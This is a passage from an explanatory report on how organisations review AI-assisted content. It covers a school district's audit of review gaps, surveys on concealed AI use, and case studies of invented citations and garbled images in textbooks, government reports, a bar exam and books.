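| Main chapters, 140 pages | Curriculum officer, with an AI system | Science teacher, partly against a textbook | Six hours, meant for all 200 pages | Yes | Comments on 40 pages; sign-off by head of curriculum | Unsuitable reviewer: too little time |
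| Diagrams, 40 pages | Design studio, with an image generator | Nobody; the teacher and the studio each thought the other had | None | The teacher could have | Studio's invoice | Assumed review |
| Licensed chapter, 20 pages | Outside publisher, which may use AI | Nobody at the district; the contract promises "editorial review" | Unknown | The district could refuse the chapter | Contract | No reviewer that the district can identify |
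| Answer sheet | Curriculum officer, with an AI system | The same officer, from memory | 20 minutes | Yes | Officer's own approval | Self-approval |
| Spanish edition | Translation software | Office assistant who speaks Spanish, against the English text | One hour | No, can only report problems | One email | Unsuitable reviewer: lacks scientific expertise, authority and time |
| Diagram captions on the website | Web editor, with an AI tool that shortens them | Nobody | None | Nobody has the chance | Version history | Change after sign-off |
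| Online quiz | Learning platform, automatically | Nobody | None | Nobody has the chance | Platform log | No reviewer |
| Social media posts | Communications officer, with an AI system | Communications manager, for tone only | Two minutes a post | Yes | Scheduling log | No reviewer of the substance |

The teacher tells the auditor that she checked the first 40 pages of the main chapters against a textbook, at about six minutes a page, then realised she was running out of time and read the other 100 pages quickly. The timing is consistent with her account, since the first 40 pages took four hours and left 1.2 minutes for each of the rest. The version history is also consistent, with comments on many of the first 40 pages and none after that. The lack of later comments alone would have been ambiguous, because she might have read those pages carefully and found nothing wrong.

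The district's coverage depends on what counts as examining a page. The teacher read 140 of the 200 pages, so coverage is 70% if reading is enough. It falls to 20% if she must also have checked the facts, which is the minimum in the European Commission's definition of human review. The head of curriculum signed off all 200 pages in good faith, because the procedure didn't require the teacher to report how far she had got.

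The teacher would need 20 hours to check every page at six minutes each. If the district can't give her more than the six hours she has, she can check only 60 pages, and it should choose the 60 where an error could do the most harm. Instructions for experiments should come before eruption dates, because a wrong quantity of acid could injure a pupil. The district should then either delay the other pages or openly accept the risk of releasing them and record that nobody has checked them.

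Some of the other gaps take little or no reviewing time to close. The district can turn off the automatic quiz, lock the captions after sign-off and find out from the publisher who reviewed the licensed chapter. The diagrams and the Spanish edition need more reviewing time. A science teacher who reads Spanish could at least check the safety instructions in the Spanish edition, provided she can also stop the release.

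### What a map can miss

Auditors rely on staff to tell them where they use AI, but staff may not tell them. Participants in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of knowledge workers, worried that colleagues would judge them for using generative AI, even when they could see that its use was common. In the district, an officer might describe the monthly newsletter as his own writing when an AI system drafts most of it. The map would then show a human-written newsletter that needs only a light check, and nobody would look for invented facts.

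A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The school's *Media and Events* page puts the number of workers at more than 32,000. Its *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that over half of employees said they had avoided revealing their use of AI and had presented AI-generated content as their own. Two thirds had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and only two in five said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

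More recent surveys also find a lot of concealment, though perhaps less than before. WalkMe, a software company, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working American adults in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* covers a July 2026 survey of 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Latin America by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models. In that survey, 46% said they would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name, although 54% thought other people should.

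These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the surveys asked different questions of different people. Both companies also have something to sell. Nor do the percentages measure how much published content contains undisclosed AI text, since someone who once hid the origin of an internal email may count the same as someone who does it every day with articles for the public. The percentages give an auditor good reason not to accept a denial without checking, but the auditor can't use them to estimate how many hidden drafts a particular organisation has.

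Most journalists now use AI in some way. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by the media company Cision, only about a fifth said they didn't (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). Some use tools that their employer doesn't know about. Digiday reports that 42.3% of the journalists in a survey by Trint, a transcription company, used generative AI tools that their company hadn't licensed, while only 17% considered such use a challenge for newsrooms. A list of software licences would therefore miss many of the tools in use.

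Readers rarely learn about it either. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure of AI use by the author in 193 of them. They found no public policy on AI at 186 of the newspapers. Editors may still have known about the AI use and approved it, and some of the flags may be wrong.

An auditor can get better answers by asking people about their peers. Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The two figures should be close, since the students and their peers belong to the same population. Asked to explain the gap, students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming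 incompetent. Some of the gap could also come from students overestimating their peers' use, so the true figure may lie in between.

In the district, the auditor might ask how people in the office usually write a newsletter, and what they do when a deadline is close. It also helps if management promises beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for an honest answer. A more reliable solution is to give all content of the same kind the same review, whoever or whatever drafted it. The officer's silence about his newsletter would then matter much less. But this takes more reviewing time, and the district is already 14 hours short.

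Even if everyone answers honestly and the map is complete, it doesn't show the detection rate. Two districts could have identical maps, each with a qualified science teacher who has six minutes a page, a textbook and the power to reject a draft. Yet one teacher might catch nine errors in ten and the other only three. To measure that difference, the auditor needs to know which errors were in the drafts, and the teachers can't provide a full list because they don't know which ones they missed.

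## Case reports from schools and education agencies

Readers sometimes find errors that reviewers missed. If they complain publicly, journalists and officials ask how the organisation made the material, and outsiders learn a little about a review process they normally never see.

In every such case, an auditor can ask who drafted the material, who was supposed to review it, and who signed it off. The auditor can also ask who found the error, how long it had been in front of readers, and what the organisation did about it. Whether anyone has confirmed that AI was involved also matters, because people tend to suspect AI as soon as they see a garbled picture or an invented book.

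### Odisha's textbooks

By June 2026, schools in the Indian state of Odisha had received corrections to 1,678 errors in 55 new textbooks, an average of about 30 per book. *AI under scrutiny after 1,678 errors found in Odisha school textbooks* (Rout, 2026) reports that the textbooks called the Mughal Empire "Gogal" and Isaac Newton a "great pilot". They also showed a photograph of another state's legislature in place of Odisha's, and one book placed Odisha's Niyamgiri Hills in Jharkhand.

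The state's Directorate of Teacher Education and its State Council of Educational Research and Training prepared the books for Classes I to VIII. Printers produced 29.6 million copies for more than five million pupils. In June a senior official said the work had taken less than a year, and Rout put the cost at around 50 crore rupees (500 million). Less than three weeks later, Rout (2026), in *Odisha textbook fiasco*, gave 15 months and around 380 crore (3.8 billion). The cost per copy was therefore about 17 or 128 rupees, depending on which total is used, and neither article explains the difference.

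The books name a 24-member panel for syllabus and textbook review, an editorial board, a scrutiny committee and subject experts. Textbooks in India usually also go through language editing, proofreading, a trial with pupils and a small print run for scrutiny before mass printing. With so many people involved, this may have been a case of assumed review, but that is only a guess.

The errors became public through a 122-page letter from another state agency, the Odisha School Education Programme Authority. The agency included 115 pages of corrections and told teachers to use them in class. Rout doesn't report who compiled the list or how long pupils had been using the books by then. Since someone found 1,678 errors after printing, a competent reviewer with enough time could probably have caught most of them beforehand.

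#### How much of it was AI?

Parents' and teachers' groups blamed AI translation and poor editing. The senior official denied that the state had depended too much on AI, which is different from denying any use of it. By July, unnamed official sources had admitted to Rout that AI was used to write the books. The president of a parents' federation said that some teachers had acknowledged translating with AI tools.

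There is decent evidence that AI was involved, though no official has confirmed it by name. There is much less evidence that AI caused most of the errors. Many chapters seem to be literal translations from national textbooks, and officials conceded that some national text and images may not have suited Odisha. A person copying a chapter in a hurry could have left the wrong legislature in it. Calling Newton a pilot could also be a typist's slip, because the Odia words for scientist and pilot, *baigyanika* and *baimanika*, look alike.

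#### What the inquiry led to

The chief minister gave a three-member panel seven days to investigate. After the panel reported, the state suspended four officials, including the former head of the bodies that prepared the books, and started disciplinary proceedings against six others. As of July, the state had not acted against the members of the review committees or whoever gave final approval.

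The chief minister also approved a 14-point plan that requires four stages of proofreading, a trial of every new textbook, and separate approvals for academic content, language, factual accuracy, illustrations and production quality. A new quality assurance unit will oversee the process. Rout infers from the plan that people had skipped the required checks or done them badly, but no official had said so on the record.

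The plan includes locking the PDF before printing to prevent changes after sign-off. The panel may have found that someone altered the books after the reviewers approved them, or it may have simply added a sensible precaution. An auditor could find out by comparing the approved files with the printed books.

The state decided in June not to reprint the books that school year and told teachers to correct the errors as they taught. By July it had put corrected digital copies for Classes I to V online and asked parents, teachers and academics for comments. A pupil who reads the printed book at home still sees the errors uncorrected unless the teacher has already gone over that page in class.

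### Farnsley Middle School's planner

In August 2026, a pupil at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, noticed within a day that the map in his new school planner labeled Kentucky "Venecky", and he joked about it to his mother. The map also labeled Louisiana "Lookoong" and South Carolina "Sorth Cuanto". Salon reports that the planner also had a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon.

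A pupil's mother contacted the school. Administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 of the planner and had pupils tear those pages out before taking it home. Families pay $10 a year for the planner.

Schanie reported for the local television station WDRB, in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky*, that parents suspected AI had been used to make a school planner. The district at first neither confirmed this nor identified who made the planner. On 21 August, Schanie reported in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* that Farnsley had designed it. The school was one of only three in the district that printed their own planners. The records don't establish which tools the designer used, so the planner can still only be described as seemingly AI-generated.

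The garbled map is useful to someone auditing the review process whether or not AI drew it, because a reviewer could see that "Venecky" is wrong without checking an atlas. Most likely, nobody who could have stopped the printing looked at those pages, though someone may have approved an earlier version before a designer replaced the map. The printer's proof and the message approving it would help an auditor determine which happened.

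Unusually, the school printed this planner itself. A district office that checks only the planners it supplies would not have seen it, so an auditor should ask every school whether it prints any materials of its own.

### Invented references in Newfoundland and Scotland

An invented reference looks normal, but a reviewer can catch it by looking up the cited work. Two education bodies published documents with several such references.

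On 28 August 2025, Education Accord NL released a ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The 418-page plan had taken 18 months, and one of its 110 recommendations was that pupils and teachers should learn about AI, including its ethics. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), educators found less than three weeks after the release that at least 15 of the plan's sources were fabricated. Readers suspected AI, partly because chatbots are known to invent sources.

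Education Scotland, the national agency that supports schools and develops the curriculum, published papers to inform a curriculum reform that schools will adopt from August 2028. Brodie Runciman, who lectures in teacher education at the University of Edinburgh, found about 20 references in them to books, articles and reports that apparently don't exist, and alerted officials in April 2026. The errors became widely known in November.

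Much of the public detail comes from HeadTopics, a site that summarises other outlets' stories and needs to be read with care. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error* treats a reference dated 2025 as impossible because 2025 has not arrived yet, although the events took place in 2026. Its better example is a paper that claimed more than 200,000 pupils had studied Higher PE, a school qualification in physical education, when fewer than 150,000 pupils sat the main national qualifications in all subjects that summer. A reviewer who knew nothing about physical education could have caught this error by comparing the two totals.

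#### Did editing with AI cause the errors?

Education Scotland corrected the papers and added a note that AI had been used to edit the text. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis* reports that the agency insists AI did not cause the inaccuracies. However, a later HeadTopics summary, *Education Scotland Faces Backlash Over AI Curriculum And Error-Plagued Papers*, reports that the agency did not disclose whether AI was the main cause. Runciman thinks AI probably generated the original content, because the invented sources were part of the papers' core evidence.

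The agency could largely settle whether the editing tool invented the references by comparing its saved drafts from before and after editing. If the references were already in the earlier draft, the agency could then ask the writer where they came from. If they first appear in the edited version, the editing introduced them. AI editing isn't necessarily harmless, because a system asked to polish a paper can also alter its bibliography.

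The writers may also take some work to identify. Glow Scotland's *The Curriculum Improvement Cycle*, a page on the national schools network, describes the evidence papers as commissioned. If outside authors wrote them, Education Scotland was the reviewer and should have checked the references before publishing. If its own staff wrote the papers, someone else in the agency should have checked them. A policy would not have been enough in either case. National guidance on AI, to which Education Scotland contributed, already asks schools and the national education system to set up review processes and human oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish government publishes AI guidance for schools*.

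#### Seven months between complaint and publicity

Runciman had first taken his concerns to the Scottish Government, which referred them to Education Scotland. The agency says it acted promptly, but opposition politicians say ministers dismissed the concerns for seven months. Both could be partly right, since an agency can correct a paper on its website without telling people who have already used it.

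Teachers and officials used these papers. *Expressive Arts Curriculum Background and Evidence Paper provides evidence and advocacy*, from NSEAD, an association for art and design teachers, recommends a March 2026 paper in the series as a comprehensive round-up of research. That paper may have had no invented sources. But a teacher who downloaded a faulty one in March would probably not check for a correction in June, so an agency that corrects a paper should also write to the organisations that passed it on.

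The row has since spread to the draft curriculum itself, which Education Scotland published on 4 November. The teaching union NASUWT demanded an investigation and a later timetable, and HeadTopics' *NASUWT Demands Halt to SNP Curriculum Reform Following AI Errors* quotes a teacher who called the material an "AI smash job". This complaint is weaker evidence of failed review than the invented references in the evidence papers, which were meant to be reliable already. The agency released the curriculum as an early draft, and the review included comments from more than 1,400 teachers and other experts by late November, according to the Scottish Government's *OECD to advise on curriculum implementation*.

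The same announcement says the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on education, will look at how Scotland developed the new materials. The announcement does not mention AI or the invented references, so the OECD may not examine who checked the papers.

### California's bar exam

California's bar exam in February 2025 included questions drafted with AI. The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, disclosed this about eight weeks later, in April. Of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions, the test-preparation company Kaplan wrote 100, and 48 came from an exam for first-year law students. ACS Ventures, a testing company, developed the other 23 with the help of AI.

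Unlike Farnsley, the State Bar could describe a review step. It said that content validation panels and subject-matter experts had checked the questions before the exam, including for legal accuracy and bias. It didn't publish what share of errors the reviewers caught, so outsiders can't tell how well the checking worked.

ACS Ventures was also the State Bar's psychometrician, the specialist that measures how well exam questions work, so it helped assess an exam that contained its own questions. The panels gave some protection against self-approval, provided they could reject a question and knew enough law to spot a bad one.

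In its defence, the State Bar added that the scored multiple-choice questions had together exceeded its reliability target of 0.80. Reliability here measures how consistently a set of questions ranks candidates. It is useful, but it can't replace a lawyer's check of each question. If the official answer to one question is legally wrong, the other 170 can still rank candidates consistently, and the total will hardly change.

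The California Supreme Court, which oversees the State Bar, said it had not known about the AI-drafted questions until the disclosure, and it demanded an explanation. People who approve an exam can't decide whether some questions need a stricter check if they don't know how the questions were drafted.

In May the court lowered the passing score and ordered a return to the national multiple-choice test for the July exam. The February exam also had serious software failures, so the lower passing score is not evidence that the 23 AI-drafted questions were faulty. Candidates also complained about typos and confusing questions, but their complaints were about the whole exam and don't show that the AI-drafted questions were worse than the rest.

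### A yearbook made with AI on purpose

A teacher and the student yearbook editor at Central High School in Louisiana publicly confirmed that students had used AI in the yearbook. WBRZ's *Central High School students, alumni share displeasure with AI use in yearbook* (2026) reports their reasons. Only two of the featured seniors came to be photographed for the "superlatives" pages, so the students generated the pictures. They also needed cartoon art that did not infringe a trademark. The editor mentioned strict deadlines and last-minute changes.

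A graduate complained that half the students in the pictures didn't look like themselves. The yearbook staff evidently knew that the pictures were artificial and printed them anyway. An auditor who sees only the printed page can't tell whether the reviewer missed an error or noticed and accepted it. More time or better reference material would help reviewers catch the errors they miss, while accepted errors call for a clear rule about what is good enough to print.

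An anonymous reader also reported that the book gave the top graduating student the wrong first name. Nothing links this mistake to AI. Yearbooks had misprinted names before image generators existed, and confirmed AI use on one page is poor evidence that AI caused an error on another.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who drafted | Who was meant to review | Who raised the problem | Time from release | AI use |
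|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odisha textbooks | State curriculum bodies | Panel of 24, editorial board, scrutiny committee, subject experts | State agency that circulated corrections | Unclear | Admitted by unnamed officials; role in the errors unclear |
| Farnsley planner | The school | Unclear | A pupil and his mother | One day of school | Suspected |
| Newfoundland and Labrador plan | Education Accord NL | Unclear | Educators | Under three weeks | Suspected |
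| Scottish evidence papers | Education Scotland or authors it commissioned | Unclear | A university lecturer | Unclear; reported in April 2026 | Confirmed for editing; role in the errors disputed |
| California bar exam | ACS Ventures, for 23 questions | Content validation panels and subject-matter experts | The State Bar disclosed the AI use itself | About eight weeks | Confirmed |
| Central High yearbook | Students on the yearbook staff | Unclear | A recent graduate and other readers | Unclear | Confirmed |

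The column on reviewers has the most gaps. A journalist can easily interview the parent who complained, but would need internal records to find out who approved page 19. Case reports are therefore better evidence of which errors got published than of why. Even the Odisha inquiry, which had official powers, led to no public account of who had approved which book.

People most often blame a lack of time. That is plausible for Odisha, where 55 books in 15 months comes to nearly four a month, and for the yearbook. It is less plausible for Newfoundland and Labrador, where the plan took a year and a half and looking up 15 references would have taken an afternoon. A long schedule doesn't help much if nobody has been told to check the references.

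The cases also differ in what a reviewer would have needed to catch the errors. At Farnsley, a reviewer only had to look at the page. In Scotland, someone had to search a library catalogue and compare a number with official statistics. For the Odisha books, the state needed people who knew its geography and read Odia well. Adding one more general read-through would catch errors like "Venecky" but probably not another invented book.

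When an error was published, the organisations often relied on readers to help fix it. Odisha's teachers had to correct the books in class, and Farnsley's pupils had to tear pages out. Such measures cost the publisher little, but they work only if every teacher gets the message and acts on it.

### Why the cases give no error rate

These are cases that somebody noticed and reported. An error like "Venecky" goes unreported if a reviewer catches it before printing, and so does a wrong date that no reader questions. The cases are therefore no basis for estimating how often review fails or for comparing failure rates between Kentucky and Scotland.

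The errors that readers report are also a skewed sample. Suppose 100 schools hand out a garbled map and another 100 hand out a worksheet with a wrong date. If readers report 90 of the maps and five of the dates, garbled maps will seem 18 times as common, although both errors are equally frequent. Schools that learned only from the news would guard against garbled images and neglect wrong dates.

Suspicion of AI can distort the sample further. Journalists probably cover some errors that they would have ignored ten years ago, because an odd mistake is now a better story if AI may have made it. A chatbot's leftover phrases in a textbook are much stronger evidence of AI use than an error that only looks like AI's work, but most of these cases have no evidence that strong.

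The count of 1,678 errors for Odisha, though careful, is hard to compare with others because it is given without a total number of pages or facts. It also combines misspellings with false statements. Educationists told Rout that it was the highest number ever detected in Indian government textbooks, but the number detected depends on how hard people look, and few textbooks get 115 pages of official corrections.

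Books written without AI contain errors too. Odisha's education minister called the errors minor and common to all textbook printing. He understated the problem, since one error was a false claim that infertile women can regain fertility by walking around a cave, but he was right that errors are common in textbooks. In 2001, a team led by the physicist John Hubisz reported that it had compiled about 500 pages of errors from 12 popular American middle-school science textbooks, including a map on which the equator ran through the southern United States.

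To find out whether AI made Odisha's books worse, someone would have to check the books they replaced for errors just as thoroughly, using the same definition. The reviewers shouldn't know which books involved AI, because people who expect machine errors may look harder for them.

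## Case reports from publishers and governments

A newspaper that buys a supplement, or a ministry that commissions a report, publishes content that another organisation drafted. It often can't see how the supplier reviewed the content, and trusts that somebody did. The publishing body usually approves official documents and books before release, but several that came out in 2025 and 2026 contained invented sources or quotations.

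### Bought-in content

#### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement called "Heat Index", whose list of recommended books attributed several nonexistent titles to real authors. The first was *Tidewater*, a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also ran the supplement, reports that an article on hammocks cited journal references that were apparently fictitious or that nobody could verify.

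The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia drafted the list, partly with AI, for King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. He told the website 404 Media that he couldn't believe he had missed something so obvious (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). It is unclear whether an editor at King Features checked his work.

Nobody at the Chicago Sun-Times reviewed the AI-generated summer guide before it was printed. Victor Lim, a vice president of the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, explained that the company had historically not reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Because the inserts came from a newspaper publisher, the company "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". This is a clear case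 of assumed review, and one of the few that an organisation has admitted.

King Features said it had a strict policy against creating material with AI and that Buscaglia hadn't disclosed his use of it, according to Fortune (2025). But a ban on AI doesn't replace review. An editor who looked up the first title would have caught the error without knowing that the writer had used AI. A ban also gives writers a reason to hide their AI use.

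By 20 May, readers were posting photos of the list on social media. The newspaper removed the section from its electronic edition and promised to label licensed content and hold it to the newspaper's own standards, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*. Lim also promised internal editorial oversight of such content. That would close the gap in review if the editors have time to check facts as well as read the pages.

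#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system behind its automated welfare penalties. The 237-page final report, published in July 2025, cited works that don't exist and attributed a quote to a court judgment that doesn't contain it. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

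In a letter of 2 September 2025, included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte said its team had used AI tools shortly before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte had trained the team to review all AI output against the source materials. The firm wrote that people did review the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

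Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) gave a different explanation. In a letter of apology, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". On the first account, the review took place but was poor at detecting errors. On the second, people didn't carry it out as designed. Both could be true if somebody read the footnotes without looking up the works cited. One invented book appeared in footnotes on five different pages, and a reviewer who looked for it would have found no such book, so nobody can have checked every footnote against its source.

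The department had also checked the footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) includes twelve "initial formatting issues" that an official sent Deloitte three days before the report was due. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. The official had evidently gone through the references with some care, but had checked whether the links worked rather than whether the cited works existed. The schedule left one day for the department's comments and one for Deloitte to deal with them. Under the European Commission's definition, a purely formal check like this wouldn't count as human review.

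Deloitte wrote that it had given the AI tool a complete source list along with the draft citations. If so, a person could have caught the invented works by checking the finished footnotes against that list. Rudge suspects that some of the report's claims had no clear source to begin with. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, he observed that the corrected report replaced single invented references with five or more real ones.

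The papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations give some support to both accounts. They include a footnote-by-footnote check of the report, with a column for references that Deloitte supplied. Deloitte replaced an untraceable article by the legal scholar Terry Carney with a real one by him from the same journal issue, so the AI tool may have garbled the title. It also replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system with one on the structure of the information commissioner's office, a difference that is hard to explain as a formatting error.

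Even this later check was inconsistent. The report gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's report in at least three footnotes, and the checker flagged two but marked the third as accurate. The check also mostly established whether a cited work existed and had the right details, which isn't enough to show that the work supports the claim. In a query included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited Carney in support of modular software design, although his article was about welfare conditions.

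In the same papers, the department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the citation errors. The department had approved one AI tool, for analysing computer code. It demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the fee, and Deloitte did. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the report, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September. In its list of changes, Deloitte mentioned a new note about the approved code tool but none about the tools it had used on the citations.

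The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, reports that the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte. The department's secretary believed that the firm had also disciplined staff for failing to check the AI output.

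#### Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health staffing plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had prepared for nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations in the plan to papers that don't exist or don't appear to, after the newspaper checked with their supposed authors.

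One of the papers was a study of how cost-effective it is to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, named as a co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it. Deloitte had cited the paper to support a claim that retention payments save money, so readers had no evidence to consult on whether the payments were worthwhile.

According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan. It corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, reports that the health department also stands by the work because the errors didn't affect the forecasting model, which it considers the most valuable part. The department may well be right about the model, but the public reports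 don't identify anyone who checked the citations at Deloitte or at the department.

A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which eventually found it had no jurisdiction because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator oversees the accounting firm Deloitte LLP. A buyer who trusts a supplier because of its reputation for auditing should therefore find out which company will do the work and whose standards apply.

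The fabricated sources in the same province's education plan now appear to have been added after sign-off. Its lead authors said the errors probably arose inside the government after they had submitted their draft. In November 2025, a spokesperson for the education department called the AI-generated citations "unacceptable", which appears to confirm that AI was involved. As with the Scottish papers, comparing the saved drafts could show when the errors were introduced.

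#### Contract terms on AI

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates ten days after the story about the health plan, and revised its tender forms in January 2026. Bidders must now declare all intended or potential uses of AI in the work, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026). The province may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, and can require the supplier to restrict or disable AI functions. The province's procurement minister said it may also refuse a proposed use and audit the supplier's use of AI.

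Australia's federal government had issued model clauses by 1 July 2025, seven weeks before the errors in the welfare report became public. The clauses require a seller to get the agency's written approval before using an AI system, according to the law firm Mallesons. Agencies don't have to adopt them, according to *New model clauses for AI* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). The UK government's *PPN 017* suggests that buyers may wish to require a declaration where a supplier is likely to use AI.

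A clause like Australia's would have made Deloitte's use of AI on the citations a plain breach of contract, but it wouldn't have caught the invented book. The government of Western Australia found this out in late 2026 with a Deloitte report on merging three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but the report still had invented references, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

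Deloitte's report for the Western Australian government also had addition errors. In one scenario, it gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. In another, it gave the total of A$396 million and A$116 million as A$823 million instead of A$512 million. Nothing published so far links these errors to AI, and checking the addition would have caught them. The state has suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months and wants its A$166,000 back, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

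Declarations are still useful, because a buyer who knows that a supplier used AI on the references can check those first. But a buyer who wants evidence of review has to ask for it separately. The contract could require the supplier to name the person who checked each citation and to provide a copy of the page that supports it, which won't exist if the book was invented.

### Official documents that passed internal approval

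South Africa published a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month. At least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography were made up by AI, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One that iAfrica cites. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought somebody had most likely included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". He promised consequences for the drafters and for those responsible for quality assurance. The ministry apparently had people assigned to check the policy, but he didn't explain what they had checked.

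The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two threat reports it published in 2025 contained incorrect AI-generated sources. Researchers at Germany's Westfälische Hochschule found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, according to iAfrica, citing Der Spiegel. The AI law researcher Chiara Gallese blamed the lack of a mandatory verification step. But she was commenting from outside the agency, and the footnotes alone can't show whether ENISA lacked this step or had one that failed.

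The US Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission released a report on children's health on 22 May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that the report cited at least seven studies that don't exist. The administration didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, but journalists inferred it, mainly because The Washington Post found a marker associated with ChatGPT in the links of at least 37 footnotes. A person might misremember a study's title but would hardly type such a marker by hand, so the marker is good evidence that somebody copied those references from a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about who or what wrote the rest of the report.

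The president had given the commission 100 days, and it took 98. The commission included Cabinet members and senior White House officials, but it isn't publicly known who checked the references. The White House press secretary called the faults "formatting issues", and a corrected version went online within hours. NOTUS then found new errors in that version. A hurried correction needs a reviewer as much as the first draft does.

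Checking whether a source exists takes little expertise, and a sample is often enough to reveal a problem. A random check of 20 of South Africa's 67 sources would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six invented ones. At five minutes each, checking all 67 would have taken less than six hours. At that rate, ENISA's 492 footnotes would have taken about a working week, but a random sample of 50 would have had a 94% chance of including at least one of the 26 faulty ones. Finding one would have shown the agency that it had to check the rest.

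### A book that went to a fact-checker

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects the idea of truth, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later, The New York Times asked him about quotations in the book that seemed false or misattributed. He confirmed the next evening that AI systems had made them up. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research and disclosed this in the acknowledgements.

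Unlike the Sun-Times, Rosenbaum could point to a fact-check. He has said that he marked the AI-generated information in his notes and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. It is not publicly known whether the false quotations were among them or what instructions the checker received about quotations.

If Rosenbaum didn't mark which quotations came from the chatbot, the checker may never have examined them. An author who works with a chatbot for months can easily lose track of which sentences it wrote. If he did mark them, the checker either missed the errors or was asked a narrower question, such as whether the person quoted held roughly that view. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica noted that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations word for word, which is reasonable when the author worked from the source but not when a chatbot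 supplied the quotation.

The errors also differed in how hard they were to catch. The journalist Kara Swisher could have told a checker at once that a quotation didn't sound like her. The writer Meredith Broussard had really said another of the quotations, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. Someone who searched for her words online might have found them and stopped checking. Several words in a quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre were made up, though he thought that it still represented his view fairly. To catch that error, a checker would have to compare the quotation with the original word by word.

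Two days after the book's release, Wired published an excerpt, and its editors later said they had verified every quotation in it. Such a check is therefore feasible, at least for a few pages. The excerpt may have contained no false quotations, so this doesn't show that Wired's checkers were better than the publisher's.

Rosenbaum told Ars Technica that the fact-checking worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". Nobody can test the claim of effectiveness without a count of the errors the checker caught. He is correcting the affected passages for future editions and expects fact-checkers to start tracing every quotation to its source. An auditor who hears that a manuscript "was fact-checked" should ask for the list of claims the checker received and compare it with the finished text.

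### The two-headed shrimp

In October 2026, a reader of a Chinese book series on marine life in the South China Sea noticed that a giant tiger prawn pictured on the cover and an inside page had two heads. According to Global Times, the preface stated that AI tools had generated the vast majority of the illustrations. The China Agricultural Publishing House asked online shops to stop selling the books and arrange a recall.

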